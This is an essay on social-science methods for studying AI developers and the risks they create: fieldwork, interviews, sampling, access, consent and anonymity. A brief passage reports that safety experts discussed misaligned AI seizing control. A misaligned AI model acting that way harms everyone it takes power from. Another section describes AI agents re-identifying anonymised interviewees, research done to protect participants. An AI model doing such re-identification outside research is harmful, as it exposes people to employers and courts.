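# Participant observation and expert interviews as ways to study AI developers and the risks they create

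## What it means to study how AI developers create risk

Researchers can study how a group of people works by joining in and watching (participant observation) or by questioning people with inside knowledge (expert interviews). Anthropologists and sociologists developed both methods on other subjects, and some have since used them to study AI developers. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe was doing fieldwork in AI laboratories by the late 1980s. "AI developer" here means anyone whose work shapes an AI system before release, including researchers, engineers, safety and policy employees, founders and managers. Some work at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and many others adapt those models or build products on them.

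Researchers observe and interview AI developers because much of what makes an AI system safer or more dangerous happens out of public sight. Developers decide how long to test a system, which odd results to investigate, and which problems to leave to another team. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 large companies for mentions of AI risk, but they acknowledge that the companies' internal risk practices are not directly visible from outside.

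### The methods and what each one yields

Participant observation means learning how a group works by taking part in its activities and recording what happens. The researcher can record how people behave in their usual setting, including things nobody would have thought to mention. *Participant observation*, a textbook chapter by Ayton, calls it the hallmark of ethnography, the long-established practice of studying a group by sharing its daily life. How far the observer takes part varies. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* (Busetto, Wick and Gumbinger, 2020) contrasts a nurse who studies the intensive care unit where they work with an observer who is present but doesn't take part. In an AI company, observers might range from a sociologist with a job on the policy team to a visitor watching a planning meeting.

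In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer prepares topics but may change their order and wording and follow up on unexpected answers. The researcher gets a person's own account of their experiences, opinions and motives. In an expert interview, the researcher chooses someone for knowledge that comes from their professional role, and gets an insider's explanation of how a process ran. "Semi-structured" describes how the interview is conducted and "expert" describes who is interviewed, so an interview can be both, as most expert interviews are.

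Document analysis is the systematic study of texts that people wrote for purposes other than the research, such as test plans, release notes, emails and court filings. It gives researchers wording and dates recorded at the time, and often an organisation's stated intentions.

### Thinking about risk, talking about it and making it

A study of AI developers and risk can be about what developers think, how they publicly define and rank risks, or which of their actions increase or reduce a risk. Researchers and readers often fail to distinguish between these, and findings about one are poor evidence about the others.

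Risk perception is what people believe and feel about a risk, not what they do that affects it. Researchers usually study it with surveys. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, emailed people who had recently posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked for the one thing that worried them most, 3% named existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), roughly 11% named malicious use and 9% named misinformation, though a person who names one worry may have others. Fewer than one in ten invitees answered, 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the answers date from the summer of 2024, which is a long time ago in this field. Even a perfect survey of these worries would not show what the respondents do at work. A researcher who fears misuse may still skip a misuse test in a busy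 week, and a colleague who thinks the subject is overblown may run it carefully because the release checklist requires it.

Companies publicly acknowledge some AI risks far more often than others. Saeri and colleagues compared 539 company documents with a list of 24 AI risks. Among the general-purpose AI developers in their sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals in conflict with human intentions. Almost no company of any kind acknowledged "competitive dynamics", meaning a race to build and deploy AI at the expense of safety, which is one of the listed risks that most directly describes developers' own conduct. People inside these companies may still think about racing. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose a risk and do nothing about it. Their sample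 also includes only publicly traded companies, so it omits several makers of the most capable systems.

Researchers have paid less attention to what developers do about risk and what they do that adds to it. *The social roots of risk*, a book excerpt on the sustainability site Trellis, opens with the point that researchers have spent decades on how people perceive risks and very little time on where the risks come from. "Risk-making practice" is a working label for a routine decision, habit or arrangement among developers that creates a risk or makes it larger. For example, a team might shorten a test period to keep a launch date, or engineers might see the same anomaly so often that they stop treating it as a warning. A product group might also notice a hazard in a component and leave it to the team that built the component, which is busy with other work. These practices can occur whatever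 the people involved think of AI. A practice is risk-making if it produces or worsens a hazard, which is a condition that can lead to harm, even if no harm follows.

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) come close to studying how AI developers create risk. They interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, and asked separately which risks the developers saw, which they prioritized and what they did about them. Nine of the 35 described putting off safeguards under time pressure, and ten described business priorities taking precedence over safeguards. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks in other teams' components or outside what they saw as their job. One developer's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw, and fixing the flaw was "not a priority" for the team that owned the tool, so the developer's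 own team had to look for a workaround.

These answers are developers' own accounts of their practices. The interviewers did not observe the work itself, so they could not see, for example, whether a deadline led developers to drop a safeguard. Inferring behavior from such accounts alone risks what sociologists call the attitudinal fallacy. All 35 people worked for one company and had already done some work on agent risks, so the study leaves out teams that had done none. It is still useful for showing how developers' perceptions of risk connect to their practices. Developers acted most readily on risks to the product's performance, user adoption or legal compliance, and they paid less attention to job losses and other effects further from the product.

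### Why sociologists look at ordinary work

The idea that risks grow out of routine work comes largely from research on past disasters. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviews accidents in nuclear power, aviation, finance and other fields, and argues that people in the organisations typically knew of the hazards beforehand but that social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. The US Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul of the submarine *USS Scorpion* to return it to service faster, and the submarine later sank. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a stress test, found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and then changed the assumptions in its model. The bank failed about two and a half years later. Diane Vaughan, who studied the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, used the term "normalization of deviance"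 for one process that keeps organisations from acting on known hazards.

When a project runs late and the launch date is fixed, developers tend to make up the time by reducing the safety margin, because nobody notices the loss right away. Work is also divided, so each team has only part of the evidence and no one has the job of putting it together. An accident can follow even when every component works to its specification, because the components can interact in ways that nobody was responsible for checking.

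Kroll and colleagues list likely counterparts in AI work: rapid product cycles, safety reviewers without the power to stop a release, and findings about harm that go to the legal or public relations department. A fieldworker can use the list to decide what to look for. It is much weaker as evidence that a given company works this way, because Kroll and colleagues reason mostly by analogy and because accident research starts from organisations that failed. Tight deadlines and divided duties are presumably also common in organisations that never had an accident. This is one reason to study the work as it happens, before anyone knows how it will turn out.

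Ulrich Beck, the German sociologist who popularised the term "risk society" in the 1980s, made the argument about whole societies. Beck held that the characteristic dangers of modern life come from human decisions and from the successes of science and industry. He called the way societies handle these dangers "organised irresponsibility". In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009), Beck describes how science, business and politics jointly produce a danger, each with its own assigned responsibilities, but none has to answer for the whole. The term does not imply that people are careless. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Society* compares the result to a laboratory in which no one in particular must answer for the harmful effects of the experiments. The IBM interviews include a similar case on a small scale. One developer undertook to make an agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible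 and added that, where it was not, this was "basically the organization's responsibility".

Beck also argues that those who produce risks help to define them. In *World at Risk* (2008), he uses the term "relations of definition" for the rules, institutions and capabilities that determine what a society treats as a risk, and proposes questions for examining them. Who determines how hazardous a product is: its makers, the people who benefit, or the people exposed to it? Who has the right to get what information, and from whom? What counts as proof? Who decides on compensation for the victims? In AI, the developer of a model often designs the tests, runs them, sets the pass mark and chooses which results to publish. Public statements about risk should therefore be studied for their effects, since they can influence what outsiders think to ask for.

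Beck's ideas need adjusting before they can be used to study an office. He wrote about societies and offers no evidence on what happens in a planning meeting. He also wrote that risks "do not exist independently, like things", while treating many of them as perfectly real, and the sociologist Deborah Lupton criticised this inconsistency. The notion of a risk-making practice requires the view that risks are real. Whether cutting a test short raises the chance that a fault goes unnoticed does not depend on what anybody at the company calls it. Beck's questions help most with the separate matter of how people came to call it acceptable.

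### Does the vocabulary assume guilt?

A developer might fairly object that anyone who goes looking for "risk-making" and "irresponsibility" has judged the people under study before collecting any evidence. Every workplace has rushed deadlines, and a researcher who uses these terms can record each one as a hazard. Developers who sense that a visitor is looking for evidence against them will also talk less freely. Beck's question about who gets to define risks applies to sociologists too, since their own views affect which risks they study. Kroll and colleagues reject the framing of AI as an existential risk and regard it as a distraction from how real systems fail, and O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% figure as a corrective to the AI safety field. A fieldworker who agreed with them would sit in on different meetings from one who thought extinction was the main danger.

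The same methods can also record how developers reduce risks. An observer who notes how a test became shorter can also note who argued for keeping it whole. In their interviews, Lee and colleagues found many working safeguards as well as deferred ones. Of the 35 developers, 14 described checks on whether an agent had completed its task correctly, seven had required human approval for some actions, and at least one had designed the agent so that all its actions could be undone. Researchers can also study accidents without presuming guilt. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that people act in good faith and judge as well as they can on the information they have. They also draw on studies of "high-reliability organizations", which sustain strong safety records with imperfect equipment, partly by paying attention to small irregularities.

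This answers the objection only if the researcher looks for both kinds of practice from the start and waits until the analysis to label any of them risk-making. That label rests on a comparison, which may show that the practice reduces risk instead. For example, an early release may lower the overall risk if the model it replaces was worse.

### An invented case: the release before the test was finished

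Busetto and colleagues use the example of a hospital that wants to know why its treatment of stroke patients is slow to show how the methods fit together. Researchers can read the written procedures to learn what care patients should get, and observe the care they receive. Interviews can then help explain why the two differ. The doctors may never have seen the procedure, may disagree with it, or may lack the equipment to follow it.

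The same division of work can be tried on an invented AI company, Larkmere, which has 40 staff. It takes another company's published language model, trains it further, and sells it to businesses to answer their customers' emails. Before each release, a safety team of two sends the model emails containing hidden instructions to see whether it will give away another customer's data. The test plan allows ten working days, but Larkmere releases its new model on the sixth. By then the test has produced four odd results, which the team attributes to a fault in the testing software. Only five client businesses get the new model for the first two weeks, and the test continues after the release.

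An observer at the planning meeting the day before would see the decision take about four minutes. The head of product asks whether anything in the results should stop the launch. A safety engineer mentions the four odd results and adds that they look like last time's software fault. Nobody objects, somebody suggests starting with five clients, and the conversation moves on to prices. The observer can record that the head of product asked for reasons to stop, that nobody had to give a reason to go ahead, and that the engineer who wrote the test was on leave. But the observer would not see the founder promise a large client a launch date by telephone the previous weekend, or any earlier release at which the observer was not present.

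An interviewer who arrives three weeks later hears about the promise and about the two previous releases, which also went out before their tests had ended. The founder says that the test had found nothing serious and that a small release was the safest way to learn more. The head of product says the safety team cleared the launch, while the safety engineer says the team reported its results and the product side decided. Each of them holds someone else responsible, which is what Beck calls organised irresponsibility, here in a company of 40. They also all describe the release knowing how it turned out, and the founder has an obvious interest in presenting the five-client limit as a plan when it may have been an afterthought.

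Someone with access to Larkmere's files can check details that people remember only vaguely. The plan allowed ten days for testing, but the release log shows that the model launched on day six, and the results file has no entries for emails with attachments, a new feature in this version. The minutes of the meeting read "safety: no blockers". Someone with only the public documents would see a release note in which Larkmere truthfully wrote that the model had undergone safety testing before launch, but did not mention that the testing was unfinished. Even the full files don't show whether anyone in the meeting realised that the untested part was the new feature.

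Some of the relevant work took place outside Larkmere, at the company that built the underlying model, and none of the three researchers would meet the people who did it. A 2026 conference panel listed by NomadIT argues that AI design, testing and use have become too dispersed for interviews, observation or document analysis to capture fully.

Under the distinctions above, the founder's confidence in the test is risk perception and the release note is public definition. Releasing early, explaining away four results and passing responsibility back and forth may be risk-making practices, while the five-client limit reduces risk. Whether customers were worse off on balance depends on what the last four days of testing reveal and how the old model would have handled the same emails in the meantime.

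## Choosing whom to study, gaining access and protecting participants

The engineer who wrote Larkmere's safety test was on leave when the company cut it short, and the people who built the underlying model worked for another company. A researcher who interviewed only those at the planning meeting would miss all of them. Any study of AI developers reaches only a small share of the people whose work affects a risk, so its findings depend on which people the researcher meets and how.

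### Whose work counts

Researchers can usually choose participants better by starting from a practice than from a list of job titles. A researcher interested in shortened tests can ask who sets the release date, who runs the test, who reads the results and who deals with the customers afterwards. Seniority also matters because people at different ranks know different things. At Larkmere, for example, the founder knows about the promise to the large client, and the safety engineer knows why the team dismissed the odd results.

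The type of organisation matters too. A frontier laboratory can change how it trains a model, while a start-up that buys access to the model can mostly only test it and add safeguards around it. University researchers may understand the same techniques without ever having worked to a launch date. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about product teams, because most of its respondents came from universities and research organisations.

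Some of the people a study needs may not know that they work on AI. Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024), in *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, spoke with a cyber-security expert who had examined a car's braking system that used machine learning to process data from each of its 18 to 23 sensors. The expert said the safety engineers who had to sign off the system believed that the vehicle contained no machine learning. This is a second-hand account of one case, but it shows how a recruitment message asking for "people who work on AI" could miss the engineers who would have to answer in court for an accident.

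### The certainty trough

Developers also differ in how close they are to the work behind a claim such as "the model passed its safety tests". *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, had studied how American engineers and officials established the accuracy of nuclear missiles. He drew a curve showing how uncertainty varies with distance from the production of the knowledge.

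People who produce the knowledge about a technology are fairly uncertain of it, because they have seen the assumptions and the awkward results. Uncertainty is lowest, at the trough, among people who are committed to the technology and rely on the knowledge but did not produce it. It is highest among people who feel alienated from the technology or support a rival to it. The blog post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) gives the example of Barry Goldwater, a candidate for US president in 1964, who supported bomber aircraft and disputed the accuracy of missiles.

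At Larkmere, the curve predicts that the safety engineers will have more doubts about the test than the head of product, who only receives the results. A rival company or an engineer who resigned in anger would have the most doubts. The prediction concerns doubt about a claim, and an engineer can distrust a test result without worrying about AI in general.

The dip may occur partly because producers keep some of their doubts to themselves. In *Wrong, but Useful*, an interview study of infectious disease modellers, one modeller says it is hard to persuade a policymaker to rely on a model while explaining that it is wrong. Another worries that openness about uncertainty could lead officials to ignore important advice. Safety engineers who want managers to act on a warning have the same reason to overstate their certainty. If they do, the managers' confidence partly reflects how the engineers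 presented the results.

People close to the work also see the office politics. *The core of the matter*, a study of scientists who use samples from an ocean-drilling programme, applies MacKenzie's curve to their trust in the samples. Researchers who had served on the programme's committees knew how disciplines competed for scarce resources and how that competition could lead to contaminated samples. They were warier about whether the programme's staff had enough training. By analogy, a developer who has watched a company divide its computing budget may doubt a safety test for reasons that would not occur to someone who only reads the report.

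The curve has weaknesses. An important one, noted in the blog post, is that the horizontal axis mixes closeness to the work with political position. Goldwater's doubts came at least as much from his campaign and his preference for bombers as from his distance from the laboratory. Lahsen, an anthropologist who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found two more. Producers were hard to separate from users, and they were sometimes worse than users at spotting the shortcomings of their own models. Both problems arise in AI. Larkmere uses one company's model and produces another from it, and its clients may discover faults that its safety engineers missed.

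The trough is still useful for choosing interviewees, as long as the researcher treats it as a prediction to test. The researcher can ask people at different distances from a claim about it, and note each person's distance from that claim, since someone can produce one result and merely rely on another. Interviewing only executives would probably make developers look too confident, while interviewing only people who had quit in protest could make them look too doubtful.

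### How many people to interview

Suppose a share *p* of the people in a field hold a certain view, and a researcher interviews *n* people drawn independently and at random from that field. Each interview misses the view with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* interviews miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of hearing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Interviews | View held by 3% | View held by 10% | View held by 30% |
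|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 17 | 0.40 | 0.83 | above 0.99 |
| 23 | 0.50 | 0.91 | above 0.99 |
| 29 | 0.59 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
| 99 | 0.95 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

One study of AI entrepreneurs used 23 interviews. With that number, a researcher would probably hear a view that 10% of people hold but would have only an even chance of hearing one that 3% hold. For a 95% chance, the researcher would need 29 interviews for the 10% view and 99 for the 3% view. As a rule of thumb, the number needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the proportion of people who hold the view. Rare views can matter a great deal in a study of risk, since perhaps only one engineer in thirty has noticed a particular fault.

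These figures are optimistic, because people do not mention everything they think. If 10% of people hold a view but only half of them would raise it in an interview, the chance of hearing it in 23 interviews falls from 0.91 to 0.69. Hearing a view once also gives almost no idea of how common it is. If one person in a random sample of 23 mentions it, the 95% confidence interval for its share of the field runs from about 0.1% to 22%. If no one mentions it, as many as 12% could still hold it.

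The formula does not hold when interviewees recommend other interviewees, which is how many studies of hard-to-reach groups find most of their participants. People tend to recommend friends and colleagues, who have often read the same papers and discussed them together. In an extreme case, 23 interviewees come from five circles and everyone within a circle agrees. The researcher has in effect sampled only five people, and the chance of hearing a view held by 10% of the population drops from 0.91 to 0.41. Worse, a chain of referrals may never reach some circles, however many interviews the researcher adds. A researcher can reduce the problem by starting several chains in unconnected places, limiting how many people each interviewee may recommend, and reporting who referred whom.

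Many qualitative researchers don't fix the number of interviews in advance but stop at "saturation", the point at which new interviews no longer change the analysis. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 as a rule for when to stop collecting material on a category in a developing theory. Researchers now often use it more loosely, to mean that the last few interviews produced no new themes, which is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Five randomly chosen interviews would all miss a view held by 10% of the group with probability 0.59, and a view held by 3% with probability 0.86. If participants were recruited by referral, saturation may only mean that the researcher has heard all the views in one circle. A stronger test is to interview the person most likely to disagree, perhaps someone who left the company or who ran the one test that caused a delay,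 and see whether the findings still hold.

### Two small studies and their defences

Crabtree and colleagues held five hours of discussion with five people: three employees of a medical device maker (its principal data scientist, a project manager and the director of research), a cyber-security expert, and someone who had worked for the UK regulator of medical devices. The researchers had no sampling strategy and spoke to partners in a larger research project who were willing to talk. Many other partners refused to go on record about what they were doing with AI and the risks involved. Crabtree and colleagues say that practitioners often talked candidly about risk, but that it was hard to get them to do so on the record.

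They also respond to the complaint that their study is small. They argue that this complaint rests on quantitative reasoning, and that "analytic insight" is what matters in a qualitative study. They list other small studies that produced general lessons, including one that used two minutes of data from two people and another that drew lessons for tourist technology from a single family's day out.

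This defence works for claims that something exists, but not for claims about how common a problem is or which risks are absent. One credible account is enough to establish that frequent small changes to a medical device can add up to a risk that regulators struggle to handle. The family study also relied on eight hours of observation, which can reveal a good deal about how people do something, whereas five hours of conversation about work leaves the researcher dependent on what people choose to describe. The three employees of the device maker attended the same two sessions, so a project manager who disagreed with the director of research would have had to say so in front of the director.

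*Big Picture AI Safety*, a study published by the research organisation FAR AI, draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how AI might cause a catastrophe and what to do about it. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024. The author sought a variety of opinions, backgrounds and levels of seniority, but also favoured people who were easy to find. Everyone interviewed already accepted, at least to some degree, that AI posed an existential risk. The study therefore can't show how common that belief is among AI developers, but it did find quite a few disagreements among people who share it. Seven respondents accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes control of the world, while two explicitly rejected it.

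The author acknowledges a second gap: many interviewees criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential AI safety organisation, but none of the MIRI staff the author approached were available. A researcher in this position could at least compare the criticisms with MIRI's published writing.

The study also has a sensible rule for reading its counts. "N respondents held view X" means that at least N people held the view and thought it important enough to raise. The others may never have discussed it. For example, four of the 17 respondents named recklessness or lack of care at AI companies as a factor when describing how humanity might go extinct. It would be wrong to conclude that 24% of AI safety experts blame recklessness, or that the other 13 respondents do not.

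### Studying people who can refuse

Refusals partly shaped both samples. In 1972 the anthropologist Laura Nader urged colleagues to "study up", meaning to study the people and institutions that hold power as well as those who live under it. She recognised that powerful people are busy, hard to reach and often unwilling to be studied. But anthropologists had overcome difficult access elsewhere, and she thought they should not give up on a powerful institution merely because they could not live inside it, since they could use documents, interviews and other sources instead.

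Hugh Gusterson, another anthropologist, studied Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, without being able to sit in on classified work. He lived in the town, met weapons scientists in their homes, churches and clubs, and interviewed them there. In 1997 he called this approach "polymorphous engagement", which means meeting people at many scattered sites, sometimes online, and combining interviews with newspapers, official documents and popular culture. A researcher turned away by a frontier laboratory can do something similar by talking to former employees, contractors and clients, and by meeting current staff at conferences. This approach cannot provide a record of how people behave in meetings that are closed to outsiders.

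Researchers officially gain access through a gatekeeper, a person or office that can grant or refuse it. In an AI company this may be the press office, the legal department or a friendly executive. A gatekeeper may choose interviewees who are articulate, loyal and up to date on the company's public positions. The gatekeeper also knows who took part, so removing names is no longer enough to hide from the employer who made a critical comment. Contacting employees directly avoids these problems but puts the employees at risk, because they may be breaking a company rule by answering.

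*STS and its Challenging Obligations* (Schyfter and MacKenzie, 2018) discusses how serious that danger can be. MacKenzie's interviewees in the nuclear weapons complex worked under secrecy rules with harsh criminal penalties, and any of them could have let something slip while trying to answer a question. People in finance risked dismissal. Many financial firms forbid staff to speak to the press without someone from public relations present, and some might treat an academic as a journalist. An AI company could do the same, so a researcher should ask early how an employer's media policy treats academics rather than assume that an interviewee has checked.

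### What a researcher may have to concede

Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid someone to reveal certain information, can bind either the researcher or the interviewee. Many developers sign one when they join a company, and it may still bind them after they leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce these terms and released most former employees from them. A researcher who interviewed former staff before that release could easily have thought they were content with the company when they were only being cautious.

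Companies may also ask the researcher to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). The device maker in the study by Crabtree and colleagues required one and had to approve reports of the discussions before anyone could use them. The published account still describes awkward problems, such as regulators who lack technical expertise, so it is more than publicity. But readers can't tell what the company removed, if anything, or what the researchers left out because they expected a refusal.

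A company has a fair interest in protecting an unreleased product or an unfixed security flaw, and a researcher can agree to keep a defined list of such details secret for a fixed time. Letting people correct factual errors in their own quotations does little harm and may improve accuracy. A right to veto conclusions does much more damage, because it gives the organisation under study control over the findings. In a study of risk, an agreement also needs an exception for serious danger to other people, and the researcher has to tell participants about it before they speak. Without that exception, a researcher who learns that a company is hiding a dangerous fault must either break the contract or keep quiet. The final report should state which conditions the researcher accepted.

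MacKenzie describes "tacit moral obligations" that come with interviewing people and accepting their hospitality. He felt it would have been unethical to interview weapons designers and then write a book denouncing them as warmongers. The political theorist Langdon Winner criticised the tone of MacKenzie's book on missile guidance and argued that he should have condemned the enterprise. MacKenzie also says that fieldwork changed his views, and that he now sees virtues in markets that he did not see decades ago. He once supervised a scholar who was deeply suspicious of medically assisted reproduction and did not want to interview its pioneers. MacKenzie thought this was wrong-headed at the time but later decided that the scholar had been right.

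If access makes researchers more sympathetic to the people who grant it, studies from inside AI companies may be systematically less critical than studies from outside, though they may also be better informed. MacKenzie responds that a researcher can criticise an arrangement without denouncing the people in it. He gives the example of high-frequency trading, where even the traders might agree that the race for speed benefits no one. A researcher could report on a race to release AI models in the same way, though readers may need other sources to learn whether anyone behaved badly.

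### Consent, and whom it protects

Research ethics rules were developed largely for participants with less power than the researcher. That description doesn't fit the founder of a large AI company, but it does fit a junior engineer there, who could lose their job over one quotation. It therefore makes sense to protect individuals more carefully than the company, and to vary the protection with a person's position. Naming a founder who repeats a public statement often carries little risk, but naming an engineer who describes a skipped test is usually too risky.

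An observer needs consent from the people being observed as well as the employer's permission to enter the building. Those people need to be able to refuse without their manager finding out, which is hard to arrange if the manager is in the same meeting. The observer can ask everyone in advance, including those who join by video, and leave anyone who objects out of the notes.

People consent to an interview before they know what they will say. In Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), the computer scientist Tianshi Li says that people reveal information about themselves gradually and may not realise how much they have shared. A practical response is to ask for consent twice, once before the interview and again when the participant has seen the transcript. It also helps to ask separately about taking part, being quoted and giving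 the transcript to other researchers, because someone may agree to the first two and refuse the third.

### Anonymity after the re-identification studies

Researchers commonly replace names with invented ones and call the result anonymous. *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026) distinguishes this step, pseudonymisation, from true anonymisation, which should prevent anyone from identifying the person. The difference matters in a small field. Crabtree and colleagues use invented first names but give job titles, so a coworker at the device company would know who the principal data scientist was. Among AI developers, an unusual project, a change of employer and a strong opinion may be enough for hundreds of people to guess who the speaker is.

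For a long time the main danger came from such insiders, since a stranger would have needed days of searching. Three papers from 2026 show that AI agents have removed much of that protection. All three used a collection of interview transcripts that Anthropic published in December 2025 after removing some identifying details. An AI had interviewed 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists.

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) tested the 24 scientist interviews that mentioned published work and linked six of them to specific publications. Some of these publications had a single author, so the link identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than half a dollar. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tried to identify the people in 33 of the scientists' interviews and, by its own assessment, got nine right and two wrong.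 The largest test, in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026), examined all 1,250 transcripts and verified a link to a particular person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors, for 53 of them.

Fifty-three of 1,250 is about 4%, so most participants remained unidentified. No interviewee confirmed a match, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully verify their results or Li's. The figures also depend on the models used, and Li expects the risk to grow as models improve and interviewees publish the work they described. AI developers may be easier to identify than the average professional in the collection, because many publish papers, share code and give talks about the same projects they would discuss in an interview.

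Participants can be harmed even if they reveal no secrets in the usual sense. Li found scientists who criticised colleagues, admitted that they lacked confidence in their technical skills, or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. Interviews about practices that create risk would contain much more of this. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the interviewer's script for the general workforce included an assurance that nothing participants shared would be "personally attributed" to them, which a participant could reasonably take as a promise of anonymity. Under Anthropic's terms for interviews completed after 23 March 2026, the company may share responses with outside researchers or journalists,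 in line with the choices participants make during the session.

Deleting names more thoroughly does not protect participants enough. After Li and colleagues ran a standard tool that replaces names, dates and other explicit identifiers on the 53 vulnerable transcripts, AI agents could still identify between 26 and 40 of them, depending on the model. Having an AI system rewrite only the revealing passages cut the number to between zero and seven. The rewritten transcripts kept at least 96% of the facts about what people had said, but only 72 to 76% of the pairings between a fact about a person's background and something that person said.

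Researchers studying AI developers need those pairings. To check the certainty trough, for instance, a second researcher must know whether doubts about a safety test came from the engineer who ran it or the manager who read the summary. Blurring their roles would protect both people but make this check impossible. Researchers can sometimes keep the characteristic their argument requires, such as distance from the safety test, and blur employer, age, location and career history.

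*Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026) proposes three levels of data sharing. Researchers can publish overall counts and the codebook, which lists and defines the labels they applied to the transcripts. Excerpts without identifying details carry a moderate risk. Raw transcripts should stay under controlled access, with outside analysts signing an agreement or working on a secure system. Restricting access makes a study harder to check, because sceptical readers must rely on the few people who can see the transcripts. It still seems the right default for interviews about risk at AI companies, because a transcript published online can't be withdrawn if a later model is able to identify the participant.

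The consent form also has to change, because researchers can no longer be sure of keeping a promise of anonymity. A more accurate form would say that the researcher will remove names and other details but that someone might still work out who the participants are. Li and colleagues also recommend testing a collection of transcripts against several AI models before releasing it. That test can itself expose participants if it sends the transcripts to an outside company's model, as can automatic transcription and analysis. In a study of AI developers, that company might be the interviewee's employer or its main competitor. Li and colleagues found that openly available models, which researchers can run on their own computers, did the rewriting about as well as a commercial one.

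### When a court asks for the notes

A researcher's promise of confidentiality does not automatically bind a court. In the late 1990s the business scholars Michael Cusumano and David Yoffie interviewed more than 40 current and former employees of Netscape, a company that made web browsers. The two researchers signed a nondisclosure agreement that protected Netscape's proprietary information for a year, and they promised to show interviewees their quotations before publication. Microsoft, defending itself against a US government antitrust case, demanded the researchers' notes and recordings. In 1998 a federal appeals court refused to order the researchers to hand them over, partly because forced disclosure would make people less willing to talk to researchers.

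Other researchers have failed in court to keep their interviews confidential. Boston College had collected interviews with former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland, who believed that the recordings would stay sealed until they died. In 2011 the US government demanded some of them on behalf of British authorities investigating a murder, and the courts ordered the college to hand over part of the material. Courts weigh the need for the evidence against the harm of disclosure, and the result varies with the country and the kind of case. Frontier laboratories are often in court, so lawyers may well want a researcher's notes on how one of them made a safety decision.

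The best way to protect participants is to keep less information that could identify them. A researcher can use codes instead of names in field notes from the first day, store the list that links codes to people separately, and delete that list and the recordings on a schedule set out in the research plan. Deleting them after a legal demand arrives may be a crime. Researchers should tell participants about the limits of confidentiality before the interview, even though some will then say less.

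## Observing at AI conferences and summits

A researcher who can't get into a frontier laboratory can usually still attend a conference. AI researchers present much of their work at large annual conferences, and companies go there to hire them. The biggest academic one is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* (BorisTheBrave, 2025), an account by an AI safety researcher who presented a poster there, puts that year's attendance at 29,000. Governments and international bodies also hold AI summits, where ministers, executives and campaigners discuss what to do about the technology.

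AI conferences and summits last only a few days, whereas ethnographers have traditionally stayed with the people they study for a year or more. Event ethnography adapts participant observation to short gatherings, often by sending a team. Much of the practical advice comes from researchers who studied environmental conferences.

### Where the method comes from

Aykut, Braun and Rödder (2024), in *Collaborative Ethnography of Global Environmental Governance*, credit the term "collaborative event ethnography" to Brosius and Campbell, who used it in 2010. Their group at Duke University had studied the 2008 World Conservation Congress in Barcelona. Nobody could follow the whole event alone, so the researchers worked as national delegations and large campaign organisations do at such meetings, arriving as a team, spreading out across the sessions and comparing notes at informal debriefings.

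A year earlier, a French-led team of more than 25 researchers had studied the World Social Forum in Nairobi using a shared observation guide. They worked in pairs of one French and one Kenyan researcher to pick up cultural nuances. A team at an AI conference might pair a sociologist with a machine learning engineer. The engineer can tell when a speaker skips an obvious check, and the sociologist may find things strange that the engineer takes for granted.

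Critics say short fieldwork loses the deep immersion that makes ethnography worth doing. Aykut and colleagues recommend doing most of the work before and after the event, and returning to the same series of events. Someone who has been to five climate conferences knows the regulars and can tell a new practice from an old habit, which a first-time visitor can't do.

In *Ethnography of the ephemeral* (2009), Paulsen describes three difficulties of studying short events. The article draws on several years of solo research at county fairs and on a team study of the Consumer Electronics Show, a four-day event in Las Vegas that attracts over 100,000 people. First, an observer has to gain entry and find a good position to watch from. Second, the people who are immediately available to talk, and the roles that already exist at the event, can mislead an observer. At an AI conference, the most available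 people are the staff at company stands, whose job is to talk to strangers. Third, a short and intense visit leaves little time to refine the research question. A team can ease this problem by revising the question over dinner and trying the new version the next morning.

### Preparing and choosing a role

Aykut and colleagues advise researchers to start preparing weeks or months before an event by reading documents, doing background interviews and checking commuting times. For an AI conference, the researcher can mark every session in the programme that mentions a risk, list the sponsors and what they sell, and find out who is hosting the side events. A dated copy of the programme is also worth saving, because organisers change it.

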